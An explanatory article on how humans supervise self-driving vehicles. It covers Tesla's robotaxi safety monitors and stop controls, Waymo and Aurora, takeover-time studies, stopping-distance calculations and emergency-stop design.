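# Human supervision of self-driving vehicles: attention monitoring, emergency stops and the limits of vigilance

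## Who supervises a self-driving vehicle, and with what controls

The human supervisor of a self-driving vehicle watches the automation while it drives and steps in when the software makes a mistake. The supervisor may own the car and sit behind its wheel, work for the company that builds the system, or follow the trip on a screen in a control room miles away. Developers have long put supervisors in their test vehicles, usually planning to remove them once the software can drive without them. Supervisors in these arrangements differ in what they can see and, more importantly, in how they can intervene.

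Observers were unsure what controls the human supervisors had in Tesla's Robotaxi, a paid ride service that began on 22 June 2025 in a limited area of Austin, Texas, with about a dozen Model Y cars. Malay Mail (2025) reported that day that the driver's seat would be empty and a Tesla employee, the safety monitor, would ride in the front passenger seat. Aregay's *Elon Musk Responds to The Suggestion* described riders noticing that monitors held their fingers over a button on the door throughout the ride. This button opens the door in an ordinary Model Y, but owners who pressed it in their own cars while Tesla's driver assistance was running found that nothing happened. Aregay concluded that Tesla appeared to have turned it into an emergency stop. Others were less sure. Engadget's *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025) mentioned a handle "possibly with emergency controls",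 and Fortune (2025) found it unclear what influence the monitors had at all. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied with laughing emojis to a video mocking the suspicion, but did not explain why the monitors kept their hands on the door.

Even if the button did stop the car, it was a strange control to give a supervisor, because it didn't let them swerve, slow down, speed up or hold a lane, as someone with a steering wheel can.

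### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for supervision. A Level 2 system, or driver assistance, steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road throughout and remains responsible. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Tesla sells to car owners, is a Level 2 system. According to Electrek's *Tesla moves ‘Robotaxi’ safety monitor from passenger to driver’s seat*, FSD can perform virtually every driving task, but not reliably over tens of thousands of miles.

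At Level 3 and above, an automated driving system (ADS) monitors the road. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system does not need a human to take over, so if it cannot continue, it must bring the vehicle to a stable stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, by itself. It operates only in the area and conditions its maker designed it for, a restriction that does not apply at Level 5.

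A car with a safety monitor can still be Level 4. The SAE standard classifies a system by what its maker intends the finished product to do, so a Level 4 design remains Level 4 while a test operator sits in the car and watches it. Aregay reports that some critics thought the monitor's presence alone ruled out Level 4, and Electrek likewise wrote that Levels 4 and 5 allow no human oversight. The standard does not support these claims, but the critics were responding to a real problem, which is that a Level 4 design may still have software too unreliable to run alone. A company that pays somebody to sit in every car with a hand near a switch has presumably decided that it still needs a monitor.

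### Four arrangements

A safety operator is a person employed to supervise a vehicle while its automation drives. Safety drivers and safety monitors are both safety operators, but they differ in where they sit and which controls they can reach.

| Arrangement | Position | What the person sees | Controls | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner supervising driver assistance | Driver's seat | Road, mirrors, the car's own display | Steering wheel and pedals | Watch the road throughout and correct the car at any moment |
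| Safety driver | Driver's seat | The same, sometimes with a display of what the software detects | Steering wheel and pedals | Watch the road as paid work and take over before an error becomes dangerous |
| Safety monitor | Front passenger seat | Road ahead and central touchscreen; mirrors set for someone else | A means of stopping the car, no steering | Watch the road, stop the car if it errs, deal with riders |
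| Remote operator | Control centre | Camera video and vehicle data, sent over a network | Usually advice or permission to the ADS; at some companies, direct driving | Resolve situations that the ADS cannot handle alone |

The owner, the safety driver and the safety monitor all have to spot errors that the automation has not flagged. A remote operator's work more often begins with a request from the vehicle. The office of Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, questioned seven American self-driving companies in February 2026. It describes people who give approvals or clarifications in confusing situations while the ADS stays responsible for the driving, which is called remote assistance. Engadget's *Tesla's robotaxis are reportedly remotely driven by humans, sometimes* reports that Tesla told Markey its remote staff may take direct control of a car in rare cases, once every other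 intervention has failed. This is remote driving, and it places quite different demands on the operator and the network.

Passengers also have some control, since Tesla's *Robotaxi* page says they can always ask the car to pull over or stop. This is convenient and perhaps useful as a last resort, but it would be odd to count it as supervision, because passengers aren't expected to watch the road.

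### Tesla, from the passenger seat to the empty car

The first rides included errors despite the monitors' presence. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*, describes a video by the Tesla investor Rob Maurer in which his robotaxi hesitates at an intersection, enters a lane for oncoming traffic and then crosses a double yellow line. In another video, a robotaxi brakes hard after passing stopped police cars that were not in its path. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, contacted Tesla the day after the launch. It is hard to tell from such clips whether the monitor missed the error, saw it but judged that stopping in the wrong lane would be worse, or had too little time to act.

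On 1 September 2025 Tesla extended the Austin service to highways and moved the employee into the driver's seat, which turned the safety monitor into a safety driver. The obvious reason is the higher speed, but Electrek suspected another, since a new Texas law on automated vehicles took effect the same day. The law requires, among other things, that driverless vehicles be able to reach a minimal risk condition. In Electrek's reading, having a person behind the wheel let Tesla run the service as Level 2 and avoid that requirement. The timing is suggestive but doesn't prove this. Electrek also called having the monitor in the passenger seat "undoubtedly less safe", though it said this did not add much risk at low speeds on surface streets. In spring 2026, according to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*, most of Tesla's roughly 50 robotaxis still carried an operator in the passenger seat.

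By then a handful of cars ran without a safety employee on board. Tesla dates this operation from 22 January 2026, and Musk announced it on X that week. Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*, pointed to a rider's video that showed a second vehicle driving behind the robotaxi, and took its occupants to be the displaced monitors. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that no one had officially confirmed what the following car was for, though the rider guessed at "validation". The robotaxi would block part of the road ahead from the view of anyone supervising from the following car, and it is unclear what control they would have had.

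Hurd also offers a reason for Tesla's growing confidence. Earlier versions of FSD handed control to the driver as soon as they hit certain errors, but a recent version keeps trying to recover while it waits for the human to take over. This reduces the number of takeovers, and a car with nobody in it needs a similar ability. It does not help with errors that the software fails to detect, which are the ones a supervisor is there to catch.

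Tesla expanded the service to Dallas and Houston in April and to three Florida cities in July. Service was still limited in early summer, as Insurance Journal described in *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). Tesla then quickly began removing on-board staff. In July it claimed a little over 380,000 miles without supervision, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) suggested that the whole Austin fleet was running without staff on board. By 18 October the company's figure had reached 3.1 million miles, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Those miles were driven without a safety employee on board, but not necessarily without human supervision,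 since Tesla's method for its safety report includes collisions that happened while a remote operator was assisting the car or had taken control of it.

In September 2026 Tesla opened rides to the public in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* reports that NHTSA promptly began an inquiry into how Tesla had certified the car under federal safety rules. Because the car has no driving controls, an employee riding in it cannot act as a safety driver. If the software turns out to need closer watching on some new kind of road, Tesla can use an employee in the car with a stop control or a remote supervisor, whereas in a Model Y it can also put a driver back behind the wheel.

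Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* listed eight cities in Texas and Florida in November 2026 and said that cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still have drivers supervising them because of California's rules. Tesla runs the same brand of service with empty front seats in Texas and Florida, so the difference is due at least as much to law as to engineering.

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether the number included supervised driving. It probably does, because Tesla's driverless counter showed 3.6 million on 25 October, according to Tesla Mag, and the fleet would have had to run at more than double its October pace to reach 10 million by 2 December. The cars without staff were not yet driving on highways, but Musk indicated in early December that they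 would soon, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). Fifteen months earlier, Tesla had put its employee behind the wheel for highway driving.

### Waymo and Aurora

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, tested for years with trained specialists in the driver's seat. In October 2020 it opened rides with no one at the wheel to the public around Phoenix. Its remote staff answer questions from the vehicle, for example about a construction zone, while the ADS keeps driving. Waymo has since passed 200 million autonomous miles, by Kothari's account, but its cars still have trouble on freeways. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports that California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several had entered active construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides across the United States and filed two software recalls.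 Nobody on board could catch the error as it happened, so Waymo corrected it afterwards, across the entire fleet.

Aurora, which builds an ADS for heavy trucks, began driverless freight runs in Texas in May 2025 without staff on board. Soon afterwards the truck manufacturer Paccar asked it to place an observer in the driver's seat. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports Aurora's explanation that the request had no safety or technical cause and that the observer only monitored the trip and helped in a breakdown. A spokesperson said the observer "could be in any seat" because that person does not interact with the truck while it drives itself. In July 2026 Aurora launched new trucks, built by International, with empty front seats. A member of the roadside assistance team may still ride in the rear on some trips, but Aurora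 says this person does not supervise the driving.

By Aurora's account, the person in the driver's seat was not a safety operator, but investors were not fully convinced. FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* quotes a Morgan Stanley analyst as saying that the empty cab removed "a key crutch for the bear case". The bank also noted that Paccar and Volvo had yet to fully approve running their trucks without an observer. The doubt is reasonable, because an outsider cannot tell whether a person behind the wheel would grab it, and miles driven with that person on board are weaker evidence that the software can drive without one.

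### Noticing the error and averting the harm

How much protection a supervisor gives therefore depends on whether they can notice the automation's error in time, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong, and whether the controls they have can then avert the harm. The supervisor's job title, where they sit and the vehicle's SAE level are not enough to settle this.

In July 2025, during the first weeks of service in Austin, a robotaxi carrying Joe Tegtmeyer, a rider who films his trips, had a near miss when it tried to run a railroad crossing as a train approached. Fortune (2025) treated the episode as evidence that the cars still needed humans to prevent collisions. A monitor in the car has to realise that it is not going to stop, even though it has stopped properly at everything else that day. The stop control then has to halt the car within the remaining distance, and pressing it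 two seconds too late may leave the car standing on the rails.

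## Working out whether the supervisor has time to act

A supervisor's time budget runs from the moment someone could first recognise a hazard to the last moment when action would still avoid the crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph when a stalled truck comes into view 60 metres ahead. With hard braking the car needs about 23 metres to stop, so the brakes have to come on within the first 37 metres, which the car covers in 2.1 seconds. An attentive supervisor will make better use of this time but can't extend it, because it depends on the car's speed, its brakes and how far away the hazard becomes visible.

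In those 2.1 seconds, the supervisor has to notice the truck, judge that the automation will not deal with it, and move a hand or foot to the control. The vehicle also has to respond and begin to slow down in that time, which takes a moment even with a brake pedal and longer if the command travels over a network. Someone driving without automation also has to notice the truck and brake, but doesn't have to work out whether the car will brake by itself.

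### Stopping distance

Until the brakes act, the car keeps its speed. If the supervisor and the machine together take t seconds at speed v, the car covers a distance of vt before it starts to slow. Braking at a constant deceleration a then takes another v²/(2a), so the total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The table uses an assumed deceleration of 7 m/s² for hard braking on a dry road, not a measurement from any particular vehicle.

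| Speed | Braking alone | Total with a 1-second response | Total with a 2.5-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 9 m | 20 m | 37 m |
| 40 mph (17.9 m/s) | 23 m | 41 m | 68 m |
| 65 mph (29.1 m/s) | 60 m | 89 m | 133 m |

At 25 mph with the slower response, the car covers about three quarters of its 37-metre stopping distance before the brakes take effect. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it makes up a much larger share of the total on a highway, but even at 65 mph the car covers over half of the 133 metres before it starts to slow.

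If an obstacle appears just far enough away for the car to stop when the supervisor responds in one second, a supervisor who takes 2.5 seconds will hit it. At 25 and 40 mph, the car will hit it at full speed because it gets there before the brakes come on. At 65 mph, the car will hit it at about 55 mph.

The deceleration also needs checking, particularly if the stop control sends a request to software, which may brake more gently than a foot on the pedal would. At 3.5 m/s² the braking distance doubles, and the budget for the stalled truck falls from 2.1 seconds to 0.8, which hardly anybody could meet.

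### Judging whether the automation will cope

A driver who sees a stopped truck brakes, but a supervisor has to predict what the software will do, and it will nearly always brake without help. Supervisors who act at the first doubt will repeatedly stop the car needlessly, which annoys riders, spoils the test and can surprise the driver behind. But if they wait for proof that the car has made an error, they have less time to react than a driver would have had.

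How much less depends on how the car normally brakes. If it usually slows at a comfortable rate b, it starts braking at a distance of v²/(2b) from the point where it has to stop. Emergency braking at the higher rate a can wait until v²/(2a). A supervisor who trusts the car until it has passed its usual braking point therefore has

(v/2) × (1/b − 1/a)

seconds left. With an assumed comfortable rate of 3 m/s² and emergency braking at 7 m/s², this comes to 1.1 seconds at 25 mph, 1.7 seconds at 40 mph and 2.8 seconds at 65 mph. Oddly, the slowest car leaves the least time. It begins its normal braking so close to the obstacle that little road remains once it has failed to do so.

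Driving style therefore affects how well a person can supervise the car. If the same car slowed at 2 m/s², the supervisor at 40 mph would have 3.2 seconds after the missed braking point instead of 1.7. A system that brakes late, as a confident human might, gives its supervisor much later notice of an error than one that brakes early, even if both stop equally reliably. Inconsistent braking is worse, because the supervisor then has no usual braking point to go by.

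Experiments support the idea that judging the automation takes time. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier work by Piccinini and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Drivers took longer to brake when it failed without warning than when they were driving manually. One model that reproduces the delay assumes that drivers closing in on the car ahead ignore the part of the approach they expect the automation to handle, and react only to the rest. This is a sensible way to supervise automation that works, but it leaves drivers less time to act when the automation fails.

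Supervisors could judge faster if they knew what the car was about to do. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 people in a simulator where the automation steered toward a motorcyclist in every automated trial, and only the participant could prevent the collision, by steering away. Participants felt less in control when the car's intentions differed from their own and when it resisted their steering. The researchers recommend that automation signal its intentions by sound, display or force on the wheel. The study supports that recommendation, but it measured how much control people felt they had, in a small group of young adults from one university, and doesn't show how many seconds such signals would save.

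### When the car asks for help

Most research on takeovers concerns Level 3 cars, which issue a request when the human needs to drive. A supervisor has to judge without such a request whether the automation will cope. But participants in these studies are often reading, talking or watching a video when the request comes, while a supervisor should be looking at the road. For both reasons, the takeover times measured in these studies do not transfer directly to supervision.

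*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way. An earlier meta-analysis collected 520 cases, whose mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distributions also have a long tail of slow responses, and these are the ones that end in crashes. Planning around the average will therefore leave a sizeable share of people without enough time.

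Circumstances account for part of the spread. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Older drivers in that experiment were no slower than young ones, but in another they were slower by about 0.7 seconds. Drivers also take longer when they have more time available. In a further experiment, the mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an eleven-second one. So a planner can't look up a fixed human takeover time and subtract it from the budget.

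These studies count the budget from the request to the moment the car would reach the obstacle or other limit at its present speed, which is more generous than the definition used for the stalled truck. At 65 mph, braking must start at least 2.1 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle to prevent a collision, so a seven-second warning leaves the driver 4.9 seconds to begin. Experimenters have often used seven seconds, and the budgets they recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds. When Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the recommended budgets, an average of 6 seconds remained, compared with a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Drivers apparently need about twice as long to understand the traffic and finish the manoeuvre comfortably as they do to first touch the controls.

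In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) analysed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers. The drivers did a memory task at 100 km/h until they were asked to take over, seven seconds before a collision. They had to press a button to regain control and then steer around the crash. Drivers who had been more alert and had glanced at the road more often pressed the button sooner. Their first conscious input depended more on spare capacity, meaning how capable they felt relative to how demanding the task seemed. A drill that only times how quickly a safety monitor presses a stop button therefore tests the quick reaction but not the decision.

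The type of hazard also affects how much time the driver needs. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) asked 38 drivers to take over either when a pedestrian walked into the road or when a crashed car blocked a lane. The pedestrian led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, while a conversation or memory task beforehand made less difference. Unlike a stopped car, a moving pedestrian forces the driver to keep revising the plan. The study timed each manoeuvre from the driver's first input until the hazard was cleared, so the result concerns what happens after the driver reacts.

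Some researchers want the car to adjust the timing of its warning to the driver. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers in a Delft simulator responded to takeover requests with seven seconds' warning, then said how many seconds they would add or remove. This approach only works if the software detects the problem early enough to give the driver that time. In road tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars reached the limits of their lane keeping and alerted the driver to take over only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. It is safer for a supervisor to assume that such a car will give no warning.

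### Silent failures

In a silent failure, the automation goes wrong without alerting anyone. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) focuses on cases where the system's perception or plan does not match the actual hazard, so it issues no takeover request. It cites experiments in which drivers braked later after such failures than in manual driving, and in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of the lane more often. An on-board safety operator is there mainly to catch these failures.

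The simulator experiment by Mole and colleagues gives the clearest timings. Participants watched the car steer itself round a bend until, at some point in each 15-second trial, it began to drift. They took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. The drift ranged from negligible to severe, and the researchers measured severity by how long the car would take to reach the edge of the road if the participant did nothing. For each extra second before the car would reach the edge, participants responded about 0.64 seconds later, so their margin grew by only about 0.36 seconds. According to the fitted line, a driver takes over after about 1.6 seconds if the car would reach the edge in 3 seconds, and after about 3.5 seconds if it would take 6.

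A slow drift is harder to recognise as an error, and people seem to wait for more evidence before they act. A planner who gives the supervisor an extra second, for instance by choosing a wider road, should therefore expect to add roughly a third of a second to the safety margin.

Participants left the road in only 0.25% of trials. But each trial lasted just 15 seconds, participants were watching for a failure, and something went at least slightly wrong every time. A safety operator may wait weeks for a failure. The results are best read as showing what people can do when they expect trouble, before their attention declines over a long shift. Even so, the model fitted to the data predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in some plausible failures, because responses varied so much. About 61% of the predicted spread came from differences between one response and the next by the same person, and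 about 35% from differences between people. If that holds outside the simulator, hiring only fast responders will remove less than half of the variation. The sample was small, and the researchers treat these proportions as approximate.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems, and selected 6,206 in which the driver was only keeping a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged, typically by less than a tenth of a second. The logged time of disengagement is therefore a poor measure of when the driver responded, and it doesn't show when the hazard first became visible.

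In the same data, danger often increased after the human took over. Time-to-collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Among 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing in when the system disengaged, 78.5% reached a lower time-to-collision in the next five seconds than in the five seconds before. For takeovers with braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Those 1.2 seconds aren't a reaction time, since most of these drivers had already reacted.

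The 78.5% partly reflects how time-to-collision is calculated. If the gap is s and the closing speed c, time-to-collision starts to rise only when the car brakes harder than c²/s relative to the vehicle ahead, but half that deceleration is enough to avoid a collision. With a gap of 25 metres closing at 10 m/s, a driver who brakes at 2 m/s² avoids the crash, but time-to-collision keeps falling until the deceleration passes 4 m/s². Many of these drivers may therefore have had the situation under control, though others had little margin. In a separate review of 749 safety-critical cases, Wang and Zhou found 323 in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle in its path, and in 40% of those the time-to-collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover. In about 30% of the rapid approaches, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the logged signals, appeared in them late or did not match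 them. The recordings do not identify the cause, but this is roughly what a silent failure would look like. The dataset contains only occasions when a driver took over, so it can't be used to estimate how often drivers fail to.

Older figures for test drivers look more reassuring, but they are now mainly of historical interest. Developers testing on public roads had to report disengagements, in which either the software gave up control or the test driver took over, and some early reports included reaction times. Favarò and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,143 of these cases from four manufacturers, whose mean reaction times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data. The companies timed their own drivers, and a time counted from an alert or from the driver's recognition of an error omits the noticing and judging that came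 first. Using 1.14 seconds as the supervisor's whole response time in the stopping-distance formula therefore assumes that noticing and judging take no time.

### What a hand on the control saves

If the door button in Tesla's first robotaxis did stop the car, the monitors' habit of keeping their fingers over it shortened the movement stage, because they only had to press. It did not shorten the time they needed to notice the hazard or judge that the car would not handle it.

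Saving a fraction of a second can turn a serious collision into a minor one, even if it doesn't prevent it. Suppose a ready hand saves 0.3 seconds, an assumed figure that is probably reasonable for a short reach. The car then stops 3.4 metres sooner at 25 mph, 5.4 metres sooner at 40 mph and 8.7 metres sooner at 65 mph. A supervisor who takes 2.5 seconds hits the stalled truck 60 metres away at about 23 mph, while one who takes 2.2 seconds hits it at about 12 mph. The difference is this large because braking removes most of the speed in the last few metres.

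In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, participants' hands were almost ready, because the paddle was within reach of fingers on the wheel. They still needed about 1.6 seconds to respond when the failure gave them 3 seconds. They must have spent nearly all of that time noticing the drift and deciding that it was an error. This fits with two studies cited in the review by Liang and colleagues, in which the time drivers took to get physically ready changed little from one scenario to another. So a ready hand should save a similar amount of time whatever the hazard, while the time needed to notice and judge the hazard can vary by several seconds.

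Readiness also has a small drawback, because a hand or foot resting on a sensitive control will sometimes operate it by accident. In 2.5% of the trials in the paddle experiment, the participant took over before anything had failed, and the researchers excluded one participant who kept moving the wheel while the automation was steering. The saving of a few metres justifies this risk, but the control should need a deliberate press.

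### A safety argument for road tests

Before testing on public roads, a developer should be able to make a safety argument, and part of it is showing that the supervisor has time to act. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) say that the supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time, with a response that deals adequately with the failure. They also say that the failures must be of a kind that a human can supervise effectively. Developers can easily overlook this last requirement because it concerns the software, and they may think of supervision as a matter of choosing and training people.

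Koopman and Osyk treat the person and the vehicle as a single system. Its rate of failures includes the product of how often the automation fails and how often the supervisor fails to correct it. In terms of the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous errors that the supervisor corrects in time,

uncorrected errors per mile = dangerous errors per mile × (1 − catch rate)

Better software makes fewer errors, but it can also increase the share that the supervisor misses, because people who rarely see an error become worse at catching one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles and its supervisor catches 99.9% of them. One error gets through every 100,000 miles. If the software improves to one error every 1,000 miles but the catch rate drops to 98%, one gets through every 50,000 miles. The test programme is then twice as dangerous, even though the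 car makes a tenth as many errors.

The two researchers expect the worst results in a middle range, where errors are too rare to keep the supervisor engaged but still too common for the car to be safe without one. A developer in this range should tighten supervision but may be tempted to relax it because the car has been doing so well. The researchers' curves are hypothetical, so each developer has to measure where the dangerous range begins for its own vehicle. The reasoning holds without exact curves, as long as the catch rate can fall faster than the software improves.

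Whether a human can supervise a failure depends partly on the time budget. A car that drifts slowly toward the kerb gives its supervisor a few seconds to act, but one that swerves into the next lane half a second before it would hit someone leaves too little time for even an alert supervisor to react. A catch rate averaged over both kinds of error would hide this difference, so a developer should estimate the time budget for each kind separately and not rely on the supervisor to catch errors that leave less time than people need to react.

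A developer can also give the supervisor more time, most simply by running the car more slowly. At 25 mph instead of 40, the time to act on the stalled truck rises from 2.1 to 4.6 seconds, a gain many times larger than the supervisor could get from keeping a hand ready. But the supervisor benefits only by acting before there is proof of an error. At 25 mph, someone who waits until the car has missed its usual braking point has 1.1 seconds left, so a low-speed test programme should tell its supervisors to step in early and accept the needless stops that result.

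## Choosing the control: wheel and pedals, stop button or door switch

Even a supervisor who notices an error in time can do only what the controls allow. A stop button sends a single command, and the vehicle's designers decide beforehand how the car carries it out.

Access to the steering wheel would have been useful when a Tesla robotaxi drove into an oncoming lane in the first days of the service. The Star's *Tesla's robotaxi peppered with driving mistakes in Texas tests* (2025) reports that the wheel wobbled as the car was about to turn left. The car then went straight and spent about six seconds in the wrong lane. A safety driver could have steered it through the turn, but the monitor in the passenger seat could at most stop the car.

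### One hazard, several controls

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 25 mph entirely in the oncoming lane, and another car is approaching at the same speed. They are 80 metres apart when the supervisor operates the control, so they will meet in 3.6 seconds if neither car changes speed or direction.

With a wheel, the supervisor can steer back. If the car accelerates sideways at a rate a for the first half of the move and at the same rate in the opposite direction for the second half, shifting by a distance y takes

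2 × √(y/a)

seconds. For a lane 3.5 metres wide and an assumed sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², this comes to 2.2 seconds. The robotaxi is back in its own lane 1.4 seconds before the cars would have met, provided that the lane is free. The supervisor has to check this first, and in the real incident there was a car behind.

If a stop button makes the robotaxi brake hard, at 7 m/s², it stops in 1.6 seconds, still in the wrong lane. The other car is then 53 metres away and would take another 4.7 seconds to reach it. Its driver can stop within 37 metres even with a slow response of 2.5 seconds, so there is probably no crash. If the cars do collide, their closing speed is 25 mph instead of 50. The button is therefore useful here, but it relies on the other driver to avoid the collision.

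Steering has a bigger advantage if the supervisor catches the drift early. When the car is only a metre over the line, steering back takes about 1.2 seconds. Braking to a halt takes longer and leaves the car over the line. The advantage disappears when the cars are only 40 metres apart, because they will meet in 1.8 seconds and the robotaxi can't cross a full lane in that time. Braking is then the better choice, and a supervisor with a wheel can also begin to steer away.

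Accelerating would make this hazard worse, but it helps when a car has stopped across a lane or on railway tracks. A car that needs to move 6 metres to get clear can do so in 2 seconds at 3 m/s². A supervisor with only a stop button cannot move the car.

| Control | What the person can make the car do | Result for the car in the oncoming lane, 80 metres from the other car |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel and pedals | Steer, brake at any rate, accelerate, stop, pull over | Back in its own lane after about 2.2 seconds, if that lane is free |
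| Stop-in-lane button | Stop, at a rate the designers chose | Stationary in the wrong lane after 1.6 seconds at best |
| Pull-over request | Have the software find a place to stop | Depends on the software that chose the wrong lane |
| Door switch | Stop, if the car treats it as a command to stop | Same as the stop button, plus any delay in the door mechanism |

A pull-over request is the weakest of these controls against a steering error. The software may well recover when it plans a new path to the kerb, but a supervisor who has just seen it choose the wrong lane has little reason to rely on that.

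### The touchscreen button and the reversing truck

In the best-documented stop by a Tesla monitor, the monitor used the touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard. Electrek had reported before the launch that monitors would have buttons to stop the car or make it pull over. Two days after the service began, a video from a ride by the Tesla investor Dave Lee showed a monitor using one of them. Teslarati called this the first true intervention.

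According to Futurism (2025), the robotaxi was turning toward the kerb to drop Lee off and did not recognise that a UPS truck, with its reversing lights on, was backing into the same space. The monitor tapped a button labelled "Stop in Lane", and the car stopped before hitting the truck.

Stopping was the right response here, since the robotaxi was moving slowly into a space it did not need to enter, but the monitor may have taken a while to do it. flyingpenguin's blog post *Tesla Robotaxi Crime Stopped by Driver* counts five seconds in the video between the monitor recognising the problem and pressing the screen. This figure is rough, since the post is very hostile to Tesla and a video cannot show exactly when a person recognises something. In five seconds a car covers about 7 metres at a walking pace of 3 mph, which leaves room for a slow response, but 56 metres at 25 mph.

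Another ride that week showed a different limit of the stop button. A rider known as Dirty Tesla filmed his robotaxi struggling to get out of a tight car park after dropping him off. It apparently backed up to a parked car, then stopped abruptly with its hazard lights flashing. Futurism took the lights as a sign that the monitor had intervened. The rider said the monitor then got out, climbed into the driver's seat and drove the car away, though the video does not show this.

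Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else* complains that monitors often had to change seats like this while the car was stopped in the middle of the road. Walking round a car in traffic is neither easy nor safe. The European Union sensibly requires industrial machines to be designed so that operators can intervene easily and safely where they can't avoid intervening.

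### What is known about the door button

There is much less evidence about the door button. The idea that Tesla had turned it into a brake is inferred from the monitors' hovering fingers and from the owners' tests in which the button did nothing. Musk responded with laughing emojis, which were neither a confirmation nor a denial, and Aregay reports that some Tesla fans thought the monitors were just resting their hands on the door.

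The owners' tests show that Tesla's consumer software ignores the button while driving. They do not settle whether the button stopped robotaxis, because Tesla could easily have changed how it works in that fleet.

Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026) explains to police and fire crews how to keep a Model Y robotaxi from moving. The car is meant to leave its autonomous mode and park when a cabin door opens and stays open, or when a passenger's seat belt is unbuckled. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) describes the same design for the two-seat Cybercab.

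This suggests a second way the monitors' button could have worked. Pressing it might have opened the door, as it does in a parked car, and the car might then have stopped because the door was open. Tesla would have needed only to let the button release the door during a ride, not to turn it into a brake. Industrial machines often work this way. The European Union requires movable guards on dangerous machines to have an interlock, a device that signals the machine to stop whenever the guard opens.

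The plan doesn't prove that the monitors relied on this. It is dated April 2026, ten months after the first rides, and its immobilisation instructions are for people working around a car that has already stopped. They give no figure for how hard a moving car would brake or how long the door would have to be open first. The monitor's choice in the UPS incident is consistent with either explanation, and also with a button that did nothing. Someone with a working stop button under one hand might still prefer the touchscreen when the car is moving slowly.

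The Cybercab is somewhat better evidence for a door control that stops the car. According to Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026), a passenger in imminent danger can pull the door lever all the way up, which releases the door mechanically and makes the car stop in its lane as soon as it safely can. At high speed, the car may pull over instead. A light pull does not stop the ride. Tesla had therefore made a door control work as an emergency stop in one vehicle by September 2026, which makes it more plausible that it did something similar in the Model Y. However, the Cybercab has a different door, a different lever and later software.

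News reports can make the inference look firmer than it is. Electrek's *Awkward Tesla Robotaxi incident proves optics over safety* (2025) states as fact that the monitors had their fingers on a "kill switch", and Jalopnik, which drew on Electrek's reporting, uses the same term. Neither article reports a test of the button. A short trial on a closed road, with the button pressed at 10 mph, would show whether the door opens and how soon and how hard the car brakes.

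### How engineers design an emergency stop

Engineers have long fitted emergency stops to presses, conveyors and robots, under fairly strict rules. *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, defines an emergency stop as a function that a person triggers with a single action to avert or reduce a hazard. It must always be available and must override the machine's other functions, but without disabling protections such as a means of freeing trapped people. The machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the control, and the reset alone must not restart it.

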